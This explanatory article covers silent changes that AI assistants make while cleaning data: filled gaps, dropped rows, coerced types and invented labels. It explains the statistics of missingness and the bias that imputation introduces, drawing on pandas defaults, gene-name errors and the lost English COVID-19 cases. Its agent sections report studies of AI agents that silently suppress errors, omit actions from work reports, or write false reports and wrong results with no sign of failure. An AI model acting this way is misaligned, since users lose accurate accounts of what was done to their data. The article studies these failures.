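# Silent changes to data during AI-assisted data cleaning: filled values, dropped rows, converted types and invented labels

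## What counts as a silent change to a dataset?

Data cleaning means finding faults in a dataset and dealing with them before anyone draws conclusions from it. Many people now upload a spreadsheet to an AI assistant and ask for a clean version. The file they get back may contain silent changes, which are differences from the original that the user is never told about. For example, a cell that was empty may now hold a number, or forty rows may be gone. These changes carry over into any average, chart or statistical model built on the new file.

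### Tables, gaps and what cleaning is for

A dataset of this kind is a table. Each row is one record, such as a patient or a sale, and each column holds one fact about every record, such as age or price. Each column also has a type, such as number, date or text, which determines what software can do with it. For example, software can average numbers but not text. A missing value is a cell with no recorded value, perhaps because the person refused to answer, the sensor failed or the question did not apply. Some files mark missing values with a sentinel code, an ordinary-looking value such as -1 or 9999, which is averaged with the real numbers unless someone catches it.

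Van den Broeck, Cunningham and colleagues (2005), in *Data Cleaning*, describe cleaning medical research data as a repeated cycle of screening for suspect values, diagnosing each one and editing. A suspect value may turn out to be an error, a true extreme, normal or impossible to explain, and the researcher can correct it, delete it or leave it alone. Diagnosis is the laborious part, since it can mean going back to an earlier record, asking the interviewer what happened or measuring again. An AI assistant that has only the uploaded file can't do any of these, so unless it asks the user, it has to choose an edit based on the data and general knowledge.

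*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of language models for data cleaning. It divides cleaning into standardising formats (turning "7th April 2021" into "20210407"), detecting and repairing errors, and imputation, which means replacing a missing value with an estimated or fixed one.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose five people answer a survey about their age, work, monthly income and clinic visits in the past year. A cleaning script then fills in a value, drops a row, converts a type and invents a label.

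| Person | Before (age, income, visits, work) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34; 2,000; 4; full-time | 34; 2,000; 4; full-time | none |
| 2 | 51; *blank*; 1; full-time | 51; **1,700**; 1; full-time | filled cell |
| 3 | *blank*; 3,400; 2; full-time | *no such row* | dropped row |
| 4 | 29; 1,900; "2 or 3"; part-time | 29; 1,900; ***blank***; part-time | converted type |
| 5 | 62; 1,200; 0; "helps at uncle's shop" | 62; 1,200; 0; **informal** | invented label |

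Person 2 did not report an income, so the script filled in the average income of the other people it had kept. It dropped Person 3 because their age was missing. Person 4's answer of "2 or 3" is text, so it became a missing value when the script converted the visits column to numbers (type coercion). Person 5 is now labelled "informal", a category that does not appear in the survey.

The average recorded income fell from 2,125 to 1,700 during cleaning, entirely because of the dropped row. The filled cell didn't change the average, but it makes the average appear to be based on four incomes when only three of the remaining people reported one.

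These changes take little code. *Working with missing data*, part of the manual for pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, lists a one-word command that removes incomplete rows and another that fills gaps with a fixed value or a column's average. Pandas also has a command that converts entries to numbers. By default, it stops with an error at an entry it can't convert, but with the setting "coerce" it replaces that entry with a missing value and continues.

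*Data Exploration & Cleaning*, a teaching module for economists, gives a plausible example of what happens when someone tells an AI to clean a dataset and make it ready for analysis. The AI drops every row with a missing value, removes incomes above the 99th percentile, collapses six education levels into three, converts text to numbers using its best guess at the encoding, and fills missing consumption figures with the district average. It documents no reason for any of these changes. The example is a teacher's illustration, not a measurement, but the individual steps are ordinary practice. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes filling gaps or removing incomplete rows as a normal part of how agents prepare data.

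### What makes a change silent

A change is silent when the assistant does not report it in anything the user would ordinarily read, including its reply, its closing summary and any notes delivered with the file. Disclosure varies in degree, which the filled income of person 2 can illustrate.

| Grade of disclosure | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing said | The new file and a message that it is ready |
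| Visible only in code | The same message, with a script in which one line fills the income column |
| Named in the summary | "I filled in missing incomes." |
| Named with counts and reasons | "One of the four remaining people (person 2) had no income. I entered 1,700, the average of the other three, because your chart needs a figure for everyone." |

A change counts as silent if nobody mentions it or if it shows only in the code. Code alone is not enough disclosure because many users cannot read it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that the person who uses an answer in a business often could not reconstruct the query behind it. Even for those who can read code, an instruction to drop rows with no age doesn't show how many rows it removes. This part of the definition is open to dispute. OpenAI's help page, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, tells users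 to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and by that standard a visible script is enough. A programmer can also rerun the script and count the affected rows, which is impossible without a script, so changes that show only in the code should be listed separately from those not disclosed at all.

A bare mention in the summary has a similar weakness, because "I filled in missing incomes" might refer to one cell or half the column. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) describes a much fuller record, with seven items for each cleaning decision: the issue, the evidence for it, the requirement the data should meet, the rule that checks it, the action, the confidence and the provenance (where the decision came from). Any approved repair also comes with a script that preserves the original values. Few people would want to read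 all that about a five-row survey, but readers need the counts and reasons to judge whether to object.

A summary can also describe a change incorrectly. Dutta and Moharir give the example of an explanation stating that trial accounts were excluded when the query included them. This hides the actual operation as much as not mentioning it would, and also gives the user a false account.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines silent errors as plausible but incorrect outputs that arrive with no sign of failure. A silent change, by contrast, may be correct. If the survey team later finds that person 2 did earn 1,700, the fill was right, but the user still did not know it was a guess. Disclosure is also easier to check than correctness, because the user can read the reply to see whether the assistant mentioned the change. As Fadlallah notes, with no trusted clean copy to compare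 against, a suspicious value may be a true error, a rare but valid reading, an undocumented convention or a case for an expert.

### When the change is the right one

All four kinds of change have good uses. If a clerk has swapped infants' lengths and head circumferences, the correct values are obvious. Van den Broeck and colleagues say that researchers should always correct an impossible value if a correct one exists, and otherwise delete it. Dropping the second copy of a duplicated record and converting dates to one format are uncontroversial, and survey offices routinely sort free-text job descriptions into a published classification. In each case, someone could state the reason for the change and someone else could check it. Van den Broeck and colleagues recommend that scientific reports give error rates, deletion and correction rates, and a justification for any imputation. They also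 observed in 2005, before AI assistants were used for data cleaning, that medical publications rarely contained any statement about cleaning.

A change can be silent even if the user permitted it. A user who types "clean this" may well have authorised the AI to fill in missing incomes and still not know which incomes are guesses.

A silent change also differs from replacing the whole dataset with made-up data, which AI systems can do, for instance, when a file fails to load. In a wholly invented dataset, no row comes from a real measurement. After the cleaning in the example, the rows for persons 1, 2, 4 and 5 still describe real people, and nearly all of the answers are their own. Only one income and one label are invented, and they have the same format as the genuine values around them.

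### Why the values are missing

The harm from dropping a row or filling a cell depends on why the value was missing. The statistician Donald Rubin published the standard classification of these reasons in 1976. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it with the example of a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR).** Every case has the same chance of being missing. The scale's batteries ran out.
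- **Missing at random (MAR).** The chance is the same only within groups that the observed data define. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, and someone wrote down the surface each time.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** Neither of those holds, typically because the chance depends on the unseen value itself. The scale fails more often on heavy objects.

Let R be the pattern of missing values, Y_obs the values the dataset contains and Y_mis the values it lacks. Under MCAR, P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R), so the pattern does not depend on the data. Under MAR, P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs), so given the observed values, the pattern does not depend on the missing ones. Under MNAR, the pattern still depends on Y_mis even given Y_obs. The name "missing at random" is misleading, because MAR data can be missing in a very regular way.

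Person 2's blank income could fit any of the three. The interviewer might have skipped a line by accident (MCAR). In a survey that records age, people over fifty might answer the income question less often, whatever they earn (MAR). Or high earners might prefer not to say (MNAR). The file alone isn't enough to tell MAR from MNAR, because the test would need the missing values. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests finding out more about the causes, or running what-if analyses to see how much the results change under different assumptions.

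Most simple fixes for missing data are safe only if the values are missing completely at random (MCAR), which is often unrealistic. Under MCAR, dropping incomplete rows makes the results less precise but does not bias them. Otherwise, dropping those rows can bias the results, and so can filling every gap with an average. An assistant that does either without telling the user has made an assumption about why people did not answer and given the user no chance to correct it.

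### How an agent cleans a file, and where a change drops out

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a program that runs code, over several steps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, model its work on data as a chain of triples, each made up of an action, the resulting observation and the new state of the data. The agent acts on the whole table, but each observation shows only part of it. In practice, the agent previews the data, writes code, runs it and writes a summary, and a change can go unnoticed at any of these steps.

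ChatGPT starts by reading the first several rows of an uploaded file to learn its column names and types, according to a University of Maine help page. If "2 or 3" sits in row 4,000, the model may never see it. It then cannot report the problem, but its code will still alter the entry. Yan and colleagues point out that a complete list of the values in a country column can establish that "United States" is absent, but a partial preview cannot. OpenAI also warns that a file may upload successfully and still be too large or complex to analyze completely.

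When the agent writes code, the choice may be hidden in a setting or a default. The setting "coerce", for example, is one word in a longer line. A default may not appear in the code at all. In pandas, an average skips missing values by default, and a sum treats them as zero. Nobody has edited the file in that case, but the result is based on fewer people than the table has rows.

Running the code often doesn't reveal a problem, because a command that drops half the rows can still run without an error. Unless the agent prints row counts before and after, the output it gets back may show no sign of the loss. Yan and colleagues show an agent joining two tables without any error and losing a year of data. They also audited 580 runs that had scored zero on three data-analysis benchmarks, all by DS-STAR, an agent with built-in checks on its own work. In 405 of them (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking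 wrong result and reported no failure. Cleaning accounts for only some of these errors.

The last stage is the summary, which the model writes and which is often all the user reads. The agent may leave out a relevant fact even when it is in its record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing reports with logs of executed actions across thousands of real programming sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are harmless, since users don't want a list of every file the agent opened, but a line of code that dropped rows can be left out in the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at false or unsupported statements instead of omissions and found at least one in 162 of 435 work reports (37%). Both studies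 concern software development, so neither gives a rate for data cleaning.

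## What happens when entries that will not parse are converted or dropped?

A shop's file lists ten orders: 200, 300, 400, 500, 600, 700, 800, 900, "1,200" and "4,400". They add up to 10,000, so the average order is 1,000. The program that exported the file put a comma in every number from 1,000 up. Software that expects plain digits can't parse those two entries, meaning it can't turn the text into numbers. An AI assistant cleaning the file can report an average of 550 if it drops the two entries, or 440 if it converts them to zero, with no error message on its final run.

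### From a comma to a missing row

Such files are usually in CSV, a plain-text format in which commas separate the columns. When pandas loads one, it infers each column's type from the entries. According to the pandas manual, it recognizes no thousands separator unless the code specifies one, so two entries with commas are enough to make it read the whole column as text. The agent needs numbers to compute an average, so it tries to convert the column, but by default the conversion stops with an error at "1,200".

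The agent can now specify what the comma means, or it can suppress the error with the "coerce" setting, which turns the two largest orders into missing values. A later line of code removes incomplete rows. By default, the pandas command for this drops any row with a missing value, so the customer, date and product for those orders are lost too.

| What the script does with "1,200" and "4,400" | Orders in the file | Total | Average |
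|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the comma as a thousands separator | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Drops both rows | 8 | 4,400 | 550 |
| Fills both with the average of the other eight | 10 | 5,500 | 550 |
| Fills both with zero | 10 | 4,400 | 440 |

Leaving the two cells blank would also give 550, because pandas skips missing values when it averages. The average is therefore already wrong after the conversion, before any rows are dropped. Dropping the rows then removes the blanks that might have made someone ask a question. Filling the blanks hides them too, and it distorts the spread of the values, which the next section covers.

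The right repair is a single setting that treats the comma as a thousands separator, but it requires knowing what the comma means. In much of Europe a comma marks the decimals, so a script that strips every comma turns "4,5" into 45. The reverse error is harder to catch because software that expects a decimal point accepts a German "1.200", meaning twelve hundred, as a valid number and loads it as 1.2.

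Rows can also disappear before the agent has a table. If the exporting program put no quotation marks around 1,200, the comma splits it into two fields and the line has one field too many. By default, pandas stops with an error, but a setting called "skip" drops such lines without an error or warning. An agent that then compares row counts before and after cleaning will find nothing wrong, because the first count already excludes the large orders.

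### Why the lost entries are rarely a fair sample

In the order file, entries fail to parse because they are large, so the converted data are MNAR (missing not at random). Many other parse failures also depend on the value. A laboratory writes "<0.5" when a reading is below what its instrument can measure, and a survey office writes "90+" for its oldest respondents. The "2 or 3" clinic visits in the earlier survey example probably depend on the value too, since somebody who never went to the clinic has no need to guess. Other failures, such as a mistyped letter, have nothing to do with the value. The only way to tell which kind a file has is to look at the entries that failed.

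A short formula gives the size of the error. Let Y be the value and let K be 1 for a row that stays and 0 for a row that goes. Then

E[Y | K = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, K) / P(K = 1).

The left side of the formula is the average of the kept rows minus the true average. The product YK equals Y for kept rows and zero for the others, so E[YK] = P(K = 1) × E[Y | K = 1]. Subtracting P(K = 1) × E[Y] from both sides leaves the covariance of Y and K on the left, and dividing by P(K = 1) gives the formula. For the ten orders, E[YK] is 4,400 / 10 = 440 and P(K = 1) is 0.8. The covariance is 440 − 0.8 × 1,000 = −360, and −360 / 0.8 = −450, which equals 550 − 1,000.

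The same quantity has a form that is easier to use in practice:

bias = (share of rows lost) × (average of kept rows − average of lost rows).

Here that is 0.2 × (550 − 2,800) = −450. Neither version includes sample size, so a shop with a million orders in the same proportions would still get 550, but with a very narrow confidence interval that makes the wrong answer look more certain.

An assistant could easily report both parts of that product. It can count the rows it lost, and it can often work out their average because the original file still contains readable entries such as "4,400". A failed conversion discards a value that the user still has, unlike a question that a respondent refused to answer, which never produced one. Estimating the value, as one might with ordinary missing data, is a mistake when the assistant can go back and read the original entry.

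### How small losses add up across columns

Dropping every row that lacks any value the analysis needs is called listwise deletion, or complete-case analysis. It can remove much of the data. Suppose an analysis needs ten columns, each missing 5% of its values, and the gaps occur independently. The probability that a row is complete is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, so about 40% of the rows are dropped even though 95% of the cells are filled. With twenty such columns, about 64% are dropped.

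Real gaps often cluster, so the assumption that they are independent may not hold. If the same people skipped all ten questions, 95% of the rows would remain, but if no two gaps fell in the same row, only 50% would. An assistant can find the actual share by counting the rows that have no gaps.

Much of this loss is also unnecessary, because the default command checks every column in the table, including those the analysis does not use. Third Bit's *Cleaning*, a lesson on cleaning data with a language model, includes an exercise on this error that uses Canada's national database of road collisions. The task is to remove records in which a person's sex is unknown. The faulty script removes records with a gap in any column, so far more rows disappear than the student expects. The fix is to have the script check only the column for sex.

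Dropping rows because of blanks in an irrelevant column can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. If the order file had a column for company name, private customers would leave it blank, and dropping incomplete rows would leave only business orders. Dropping rows only for blanks in relevant columns still assumes that the dropped rows resemble the rest. Third Bit points out that police may record sex less often for pedestrians and cyclists, in which case the cleaned file would underrepresent collisions involving them.

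### When dropping rows does no harm

Under MCAR, K is unrelated to Y, so the covariance in the formula is zero and so is the bias. Dropping rows also does little harm when they are a tiny share of the file and their values are not extreme. Losing four bad rows from a file of 100,000 will rarely change a conclusion, though it might if those rows were very large orders.

A regression can still be correct when dropped rows leave an unrepresentative sample. It estimates how an outcome Y varies with some predictors X, such as how income varies with age. Suppose the chance of keeping a row (K = 1) depends on the predictors but, once those are fixed, not on the outcome: P(K = 1 | X, Y) = P(K = 1 | X). Then E[Y | X, K = 1] = E[Y | X]. At every age, the people who remain have the same average income as everyone of that age, so the estimated relationship is right.

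Suppose half of a population is under fifty and earns 2,000 a month, while the other half is older and earns 3,000. The true average is 2,500. Everyone under fifty reports an income, but only half of the older people do. Dropping the incomplete rows gives an average of (2,000 + 0.5 × 3,000) / 1.5 ≈ 2,333, which is too low, but the gap between the two age groups is still exactly 1,000. An assistant therefore can't determine whether dropping rows is safe without information about what the user wants to estimate.

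The result holds even if a predictor is missing because of its own value. Suppose high earners hide their incomes and an analyst wants to predict clinic visits from income. Complete rows still give the right relationship, provided that people who hide a given income visit the clinic as often as people who report it. Logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, has a similar exception. If the chance of losing a row depends only on the outcome, the odds change by the same factor at every value of the predictors, so the baseline odds shift but the predictors' estimated effects stay the same.

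These results hold only if the model has the right shape. The slope of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship depends on which part of the curve the remaining rows cover. Dropping rows also reduces precision, and in the order file it would leave no orders above 900. An analyst could use the eight remaining orders to study whether bigger spenders come back more often, but only among customers who spent less than a thousand. If order size is instead the outcome, as in a comparison of regions, the condition fails and the comparison is likely to be wrong.

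### Conversions that succeed and give a wrong value

A failed conversion at least leaves a blank that someone can find, but other conversions finish and produce a false value that looks ordinary.

By default, pandas reads an ambiguous date with the month first, so "10/11/12" becomes 11 October 2012. Since version 2.0, it has inferred the format from the first date in the column and applied it strictly to the rest. If a British file lists every day of a year in day-first format, starting on 01/01, the first entry fits both conventions and pandas assumes the month comes first. The conversion then stops with an error at 13/01, because there is no thirteenth month.

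If the agent handles that error with "coerce", 221 of the 365 dates become missing. Of the 144 that remain, 132 have day and month swapped, and only the 12 whose day and month are the same number are correct. If the file had listed its newest rows first, the first entry would have been 31/12, pandas would have inferred the day-first format and every date would have been right. Another setting makes pandas infer the format of each entry separately. It leaves no blanks, but it mixes swapped and correct dates in one column, and the pandas manual calls it "risky".

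Identifiers made of digits can also change. The Boston postal code 02134 loads as the number 2134 unless the script declares the column as text. Long identifiers can lose their last digits. The pandas manual warns that very large whole numbers can "silently round" in certain cases when pandas reads a file in pieces. Two different accounts could then end up with the same number.

Some valid entries match the strings that software reads as missing data. The standard two-letter code for Namibia is NA, and an older edition of the pandas manual lists "NA" among the strings that the file reader treats as missing. Declaring the column as text doesn't help, since the software checks for missing values regardless of type. Unless the script switches off the default list, a table of countries loses Namibia when a later line drops incomplete rows. Damicelli (2020), in *Achtung*, describes the same problem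 with "null", the German word for zero, which came out blank when a table of number words was loaded.

Sentinel codes cause the opposite error, in which the software fails to recognise a missing value. If 95 people have an average age of 40 and another five are coded -99, the column's average is (95 × 40 − 5 × 99) / 100 ≈ 33. That is a believable age, and no single step looks faulty. Turning such codes into blanks is good cleaning, but it can merge different facts. In the Canadian collision data that Third Bit uses, U means unknown, Q means not applicable and N means not stated. If a script turns all three into blanks, an analyst can no longer tell a question that didn't apply from one that nobody answered.

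### Rows lost when tables are joined

Cleaning often involves joining two tables on a shared column, for example to attach each customer's region to their orders. An inner join, the default in pandas, keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. In an example from the pandas manual, one table has rows for "foo" and "bar", the other has rows for "foo" and "baz", and the joined table contains only "foo". A left join would have kept "bar", with a blank in the columns from the second table.

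A default join can delete rows, but even a user who reads the script may not realise this, because the code doesn't contain the word "drop" as a line that drops incomplete rows would. In the earlier example from Yan and colleagues, an agent lost a year of data this way when it joined two tables, and there was no error.

Earlier conversions make the problem worse. If one table has the postal code as the text "02134" and the other has "2134" because the code was once stored as a number, the two don't match. As with the commas, formatting then determines who is dropped. Codes that begin with zero belong mostly to New England and New Jersey, so an inner join would delete the customers in those states and keep everyone else.

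Joins can create rows too. When a key appears twice in both tables, the join produces all four combinations, and in another example in the pandas manual, joining two four-row tables produces six rows. Pandas also matches blank keys to each other, which databases usually don't do, so three orders with no customer number and four customers with no number would yield twelve false pairs. Since losses and duplicates can cancel out, an unchanged row count doesn't prove that a join was clean. One pandas option labels each row by whether its key appeared in the left table, the right table or both, and another stops the script if keys that should be unique are not.

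### What the software does by default

R, the other language in wide use for statistics, makes some of these choices differently. The table compares pandas with R's built-in functions.

| Step | pandas | R |
|---|---|---|
| Load a number with a thousands comma | column becomes text | column becomes text |
| Convert text that is not a number | stops with an error | makes it missing and prints a warning |
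| Load the text "NA" | missing value | missing value |
| Average a column with gaps | skips the gaps | returns "NA" unless told to skip them |
| Join two tables | keeps only matching rows | keeps only matching rows |

Neither pandas nor R is consistently safer. Pandas raises an error when it can't convert "1,200" to a number, unless the user overrides this default, while R converts the entry to a missing value and prints a warning. When averaging a column with gaps, R returns a missing value by default, while pandas skips the gaps without a warning. R's standard regression function drops incomplete rows by default, but the printed summary gives the number dropped.

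These protections depend on someone reading the message. A person who runs the script sees the warning on their screen, but when an agent runs it, the user learns of the warning only if the agent passes it on. An error stops the agent from finishing, so the agent may change the code to make the error disappear, for example by adding "coerce".

### Gene names turned into dates

Silent conversion troubled researchers long before AI assistants. Some of the short symbols geneticists use for genes resemble dates, and Microsoft Excel turns SEPT2 into "2-Sep" and MARCH1 into "1-Mar" by default. It also reads some laboratory identifiers as numbers in scientific notation, so 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+13. Bioinformaticians described the problem in print in 2004.

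Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, measured how common converted gene names were in published Excel files. They ran a program over 35,175 files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, then manually checked each file it flagged. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. Some errors were in the first few lines of a file, where anyone who opened it could have seen them.

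Publicity didn't reduce the error rate. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) examined articles published between 2014 and 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 with Excel gene lists (30.9%). The yearly figure stayed between 28% and 33%. The rise from 19.6% doesn't show that researchers had become more careless, because the second study covered many more journals and its program also caught gene names that had become five-digit numbers, which the first one missed. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so a gene name that has been converted to a date can turn into such a number when someone changes the cell's format. About 16% of the affected files in a subsample had this form of the error.

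The conversion also depends on the computer's language setting. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 converted to August, probably by a copy of Excel set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 converted to January, which is "tammikuu" in Finnish. The committee that names human genes eventually changed some of the names, so SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 is MARCHF1. In 2023, Microsoft added a setting to turn off such conversions.

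Whether a converted gene name can be recovered depends on what else is in the file. In 166 of the 987 affected files, Ziemann and colleagues found no accession number, genomic position or other information that would identify the original gene. Some conversions also turn two different gene names into the same date. *Gene Updater*, a paper on a tool that repairs these names, reports that the tool could not resolve "Mar-01" without a further identifier, since the entry might have been MARC1 or MARCH1. Of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene symbols, 28 still had date errors.

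The practical harm is disputed. The errors are in supplementary files, and a researcher may have completed the analysis before Excel changed the names, so an article's conclusions can be sound even if its gene list is damaged. However, other scientists reuse those lists and may drop or mismatch the affected genes. The errors are stronger evidence that such changes are hard to detect. The researchers were specialists working with names they knew, yet they, their reviewers and their editors were still missing the errors more than a decade after the first published warning. Abeysooriya and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of any notification and partly to the difficulty of spotting a few bad entries among thousands of rows. A user who gets a cleaned file back from an assistant faces much the same problems.

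### COVID-19 cases lost in England

Public Health England (PHE) announced in *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) that it had left 15,841 positive cases out of the daily figures between 25 September and 2 October. These people had received their results as normal, but their records had not reached the contact-tracing system, so nobody was calling the people they might have infected.

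Accounts differ on why the Covid-19 results were lost. BBC News (2020), in *Excel: Why using Microsoft's tool caused Covid-19 results to be lost*, reported that laboratories sent their results as CSV files without trouble, and that PHE then automatically loaded them into Excel templates in an old format, each of which could hold only about 65,000 rows. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a working paper by two economists, also describes a spreadsheet cut off at its row limit. Baroness Harding, who ran England's test-and-trace service, denied in a letter to a UK Parliament committee that an old format was to blame. She said rising test volumes pushed some Excel files over a size threshold, and those files failed to upload.

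In either version, the loss depended on the size of the data, much as it did with the commas. More positive tests meant bigger files, so the system was most likely to lose cases when there were the most to report. PHE's immediate fix was to split large files.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2020), Fetzer and Graeber treated the failure as a natural experiment, comparing areas of England that by chance had many delayed cases with areas that had few. They associated the failure with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), associated proper tracing with an estimated 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks, relative to the cases the system initially missed.

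Johns Hopkins reviewers called the working paper's evidence strong but doubted the size of the effect. The economists had no direct data on which areas had delays, so they inferred them from reporting lags. The reviewers also calculated that the results implied 25 extra infections per delayed case, although each case had only about three contacts outside the home. Onward transmission over several weeks could explain part of that gap.

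Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in...*, counted 15,861 lost records and followed the people affected, comparing 15,285 of these cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing took six days instead of three. Contacts of contacts were the most exposed to the delay, because nobody had told the person in between to isolate. Among those outside the household, 7.9% became infected, against 5.9% in the comparison group. The researchers detected no difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

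The second approach includes only contacts whom somebody reported, and deaths were too rare for it to detect a small effect. Several of its researchers also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, the successor to PHE. Even so, it recorded only ten deaths within 28 days of a positive test among all the traced contacts of the affected cases, over two rounds of transmission. If the failure caused 1,500 deaths, nearly all of them must have been among people who never appeared in the tracing records or who caught the virus later in the chain. Infections were also already rising faster in some regions than in others, which could make a comparison between areas overstate the effect. The failure probably caused some additional infections, but the figure of 1,500 deaths is much less certain than the count of lost cases.

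## What happens when missing values are filled in?

Filling in a missing value keeps the rest of the row's data, which would be lost if the row were dropped. But the filled value is a guess stored in the same format as the measurements, so software can't distinguish between them and any later analysis counts the guess as another observation. As a result, findings tend to look more certain than they are, and relationships between columns can appear too weak or too strong.

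Putting a single value in each gap is called single imputation, and it is what a one-line fill in a cleaning script does.

### One value for every gap

Suppose monthly income in a survey has a true average of 2,500 and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 500, and 30% of the incomes are missing completely at random (MCAR). Filling the gaps with zero lowers the average to 0.7 × 2,500 = 1,750. It also raises the standard deviation to about 1,220, because the zeros are far below the other values. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. If income had a correlation of 0.50 with years of education, the zeros would reduce it to about 0.14. Zero is the right fill only when a blank means "none", as in a refunds column that staff leave empty unless they give a refund.

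Analysts often prefer the median, the middle value of the sorted column, because a few huge values hardly move it. In income data the median is usually below the average, so filling with it lowers the average. If the known values have an average of 3,000 and a median of 2,400, and 30% of values are missing, the filled column averages 2,820. The median stays the same, but more values now equal it, so the middle half of the column covers only the range that used to lie between the 36th and 64th percentiles.

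In a column of categories, missing values are usually filled with the most frequent category. If 60% of the people who answered said yes and 30% of the answers are missing, filling with "yes" raises its share to 0.7 × 60% + 30% = 72%. Every other category loses three tenths of its share.

### What filling with the average changes

Filling missing values with the column's average (or mean) leaves that average unchanged but distorts other statistics. In the file of ten orders, this fill gave the same average, 550, as dropping the two rows with missing values. If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), a short calculation gives the size of the distortion.

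Let a column Y have n rows and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and let a share m of its values be missing. A script computes ȳ, the average of the observed values, and enters it in every gap. The new average is

(1 − m)ȳ + mȳ = ȳ,

which is right on average, because under MCAR the observed values are a fair sample. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A filled cell lies exactly at the mean, so it adds nothing to the sum of squares but still counts as a row:

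new variance = (1 − m)σ² + m × 0 = (1 − m)σ².

The covariance with a complete column X averages the products (x − x̄)(y − ȳ). Those products are also zero in the filled rows, so the covariance shrinks by the same factor, 1 − m. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Only one of those has changed, by √(1 − m), and therefore

new correlation = (1 − m)/√(1 − m) × old correlation = √(1 − m) × old correlation.

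With 30% missing, a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.42.

The standard error, which sets the width of a confidence interval, comes out too small because software that receives the filled column uses a standard deviation that is too small and a count that is too large. It computes √(1 − m) × σ/√n, but only n(1 − m) people answered, so the correct standard error of the average is σ/√(n(1 − m)). The reported standard error is therefore 1 − m times the correct one, or 70% of it when 30% of the values are missing. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. This one extends only 1.96 × 0.7 ≈ 1.37 correct standard errors, so in a large sample it contains the true average about 83% of the time and misses it more than three times as often as it should.

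| Share of values filled with the average | A correlation of 0.50 becomes | Reported standard error, as a share of the correct one | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 90% | 92% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 70% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 50% | 67% |

Filling a handful of gaps this way does no noticeable harm, then, and filling half a column does a lot.

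The effect on a regression depends on which column had missing values. With one predictor, the slope is the covariance divided by the predictor's variance. Filling the outcome shrinks the covariance but not the predictor's variance, so a true slope of 10 comes out as 7. Filling the predictor shrinks both by the same factor, so the slope doesn't change.

That protection disappears when there is a second predictor. Suppose clinic visits rise with age but don't depend on income among people of the same age, and age and income have a correlation of 0.5. A script fills 30% of the ages with the average age. With both predictors measured in standard deviations, a regression on the filled file estimates the effect of age at 91% of its true size. It also estimates an effect of income equal to 18% of the true effect of age, when the real effect of income is zero. The filled ages carry no information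 about those people's real ages, so part of the effect of age is attributed to income, which is correlated with it.

All of this assumes that values are missing completely at random (MCAR). In the earlier example of incomes by age, half of the older people did not report their income of 3,000. Dropping the incomplete rows made the overall average too low (2,333) but kept the gap between the age groups at 1,000. Filling the missing incomes with the average gives the same overall average of 2,333 but also shrinks the gap to 667, because half of the older people now have an income of 2,333, which lowers their group's average to 2,667.

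### Carrying values forward and predicting them

In files with repeated measurements, scripts often fill missing values with the person's last recorded value. Suppose a patient in a weight-loss trial weighs 90, 87 and 84 kg at the first three visits and then stops coming. The script enters 84 for every later visit. If the patient regained the weight, the trial overstates the benefit. In a disease that steadily worsens, the filled scores are better than the patient's later scores would have been, so a drug whose side effects make patients leave early can seem to slow the disease.

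The pandas command for this fill copies the value from the row above. Unless the code first groups the rows by patient, a patient with no first measurement gets the final weight of the previous patient in the file.

Regression prediction estimates each missing value from the same person's other columns. This gives it one important advantage, because it can correct for missing values when those columns explain why they are missing (MAR, missing at random). In the age example, it would fill the older people's missing incomes with 3,000, which restores both the average of 2,500 and the gap of 1,000.

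Filling missing values with regression predictions makes two columns look more related than they are, because every filled value lies exactly on the regression line, while real values scatter around it. Suppose a fraction m of the values is missing and ρ is the true correlation between the filled column and the one predictor used. The covariance is right, but the filled column's variance shrinks to 1 − m(1 − ρ²) of its true size, so the correlation becomes ρ/√(1 − m(1 − ρ²)). With 30% of the values missing, a correlation of 0.50 rises to 0.57. Filling with the average instead makes the columns look less related than they are.

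In *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, Sterne, White and colleagues (2009) conclude that neither filling missing values with the mean nor carrying the last value forward is valid in general, and that both can cause serious bias. They add that single imputation usually makes standard errors too small because it ignores uncertainty about the missing values.

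### Multiple imputation

Adding random scatter to each prediction restores the spread of the column, but the analysis still treats each random draw as a measurement. Rubin proposed repeating the draw several times and checking how much the result changes.

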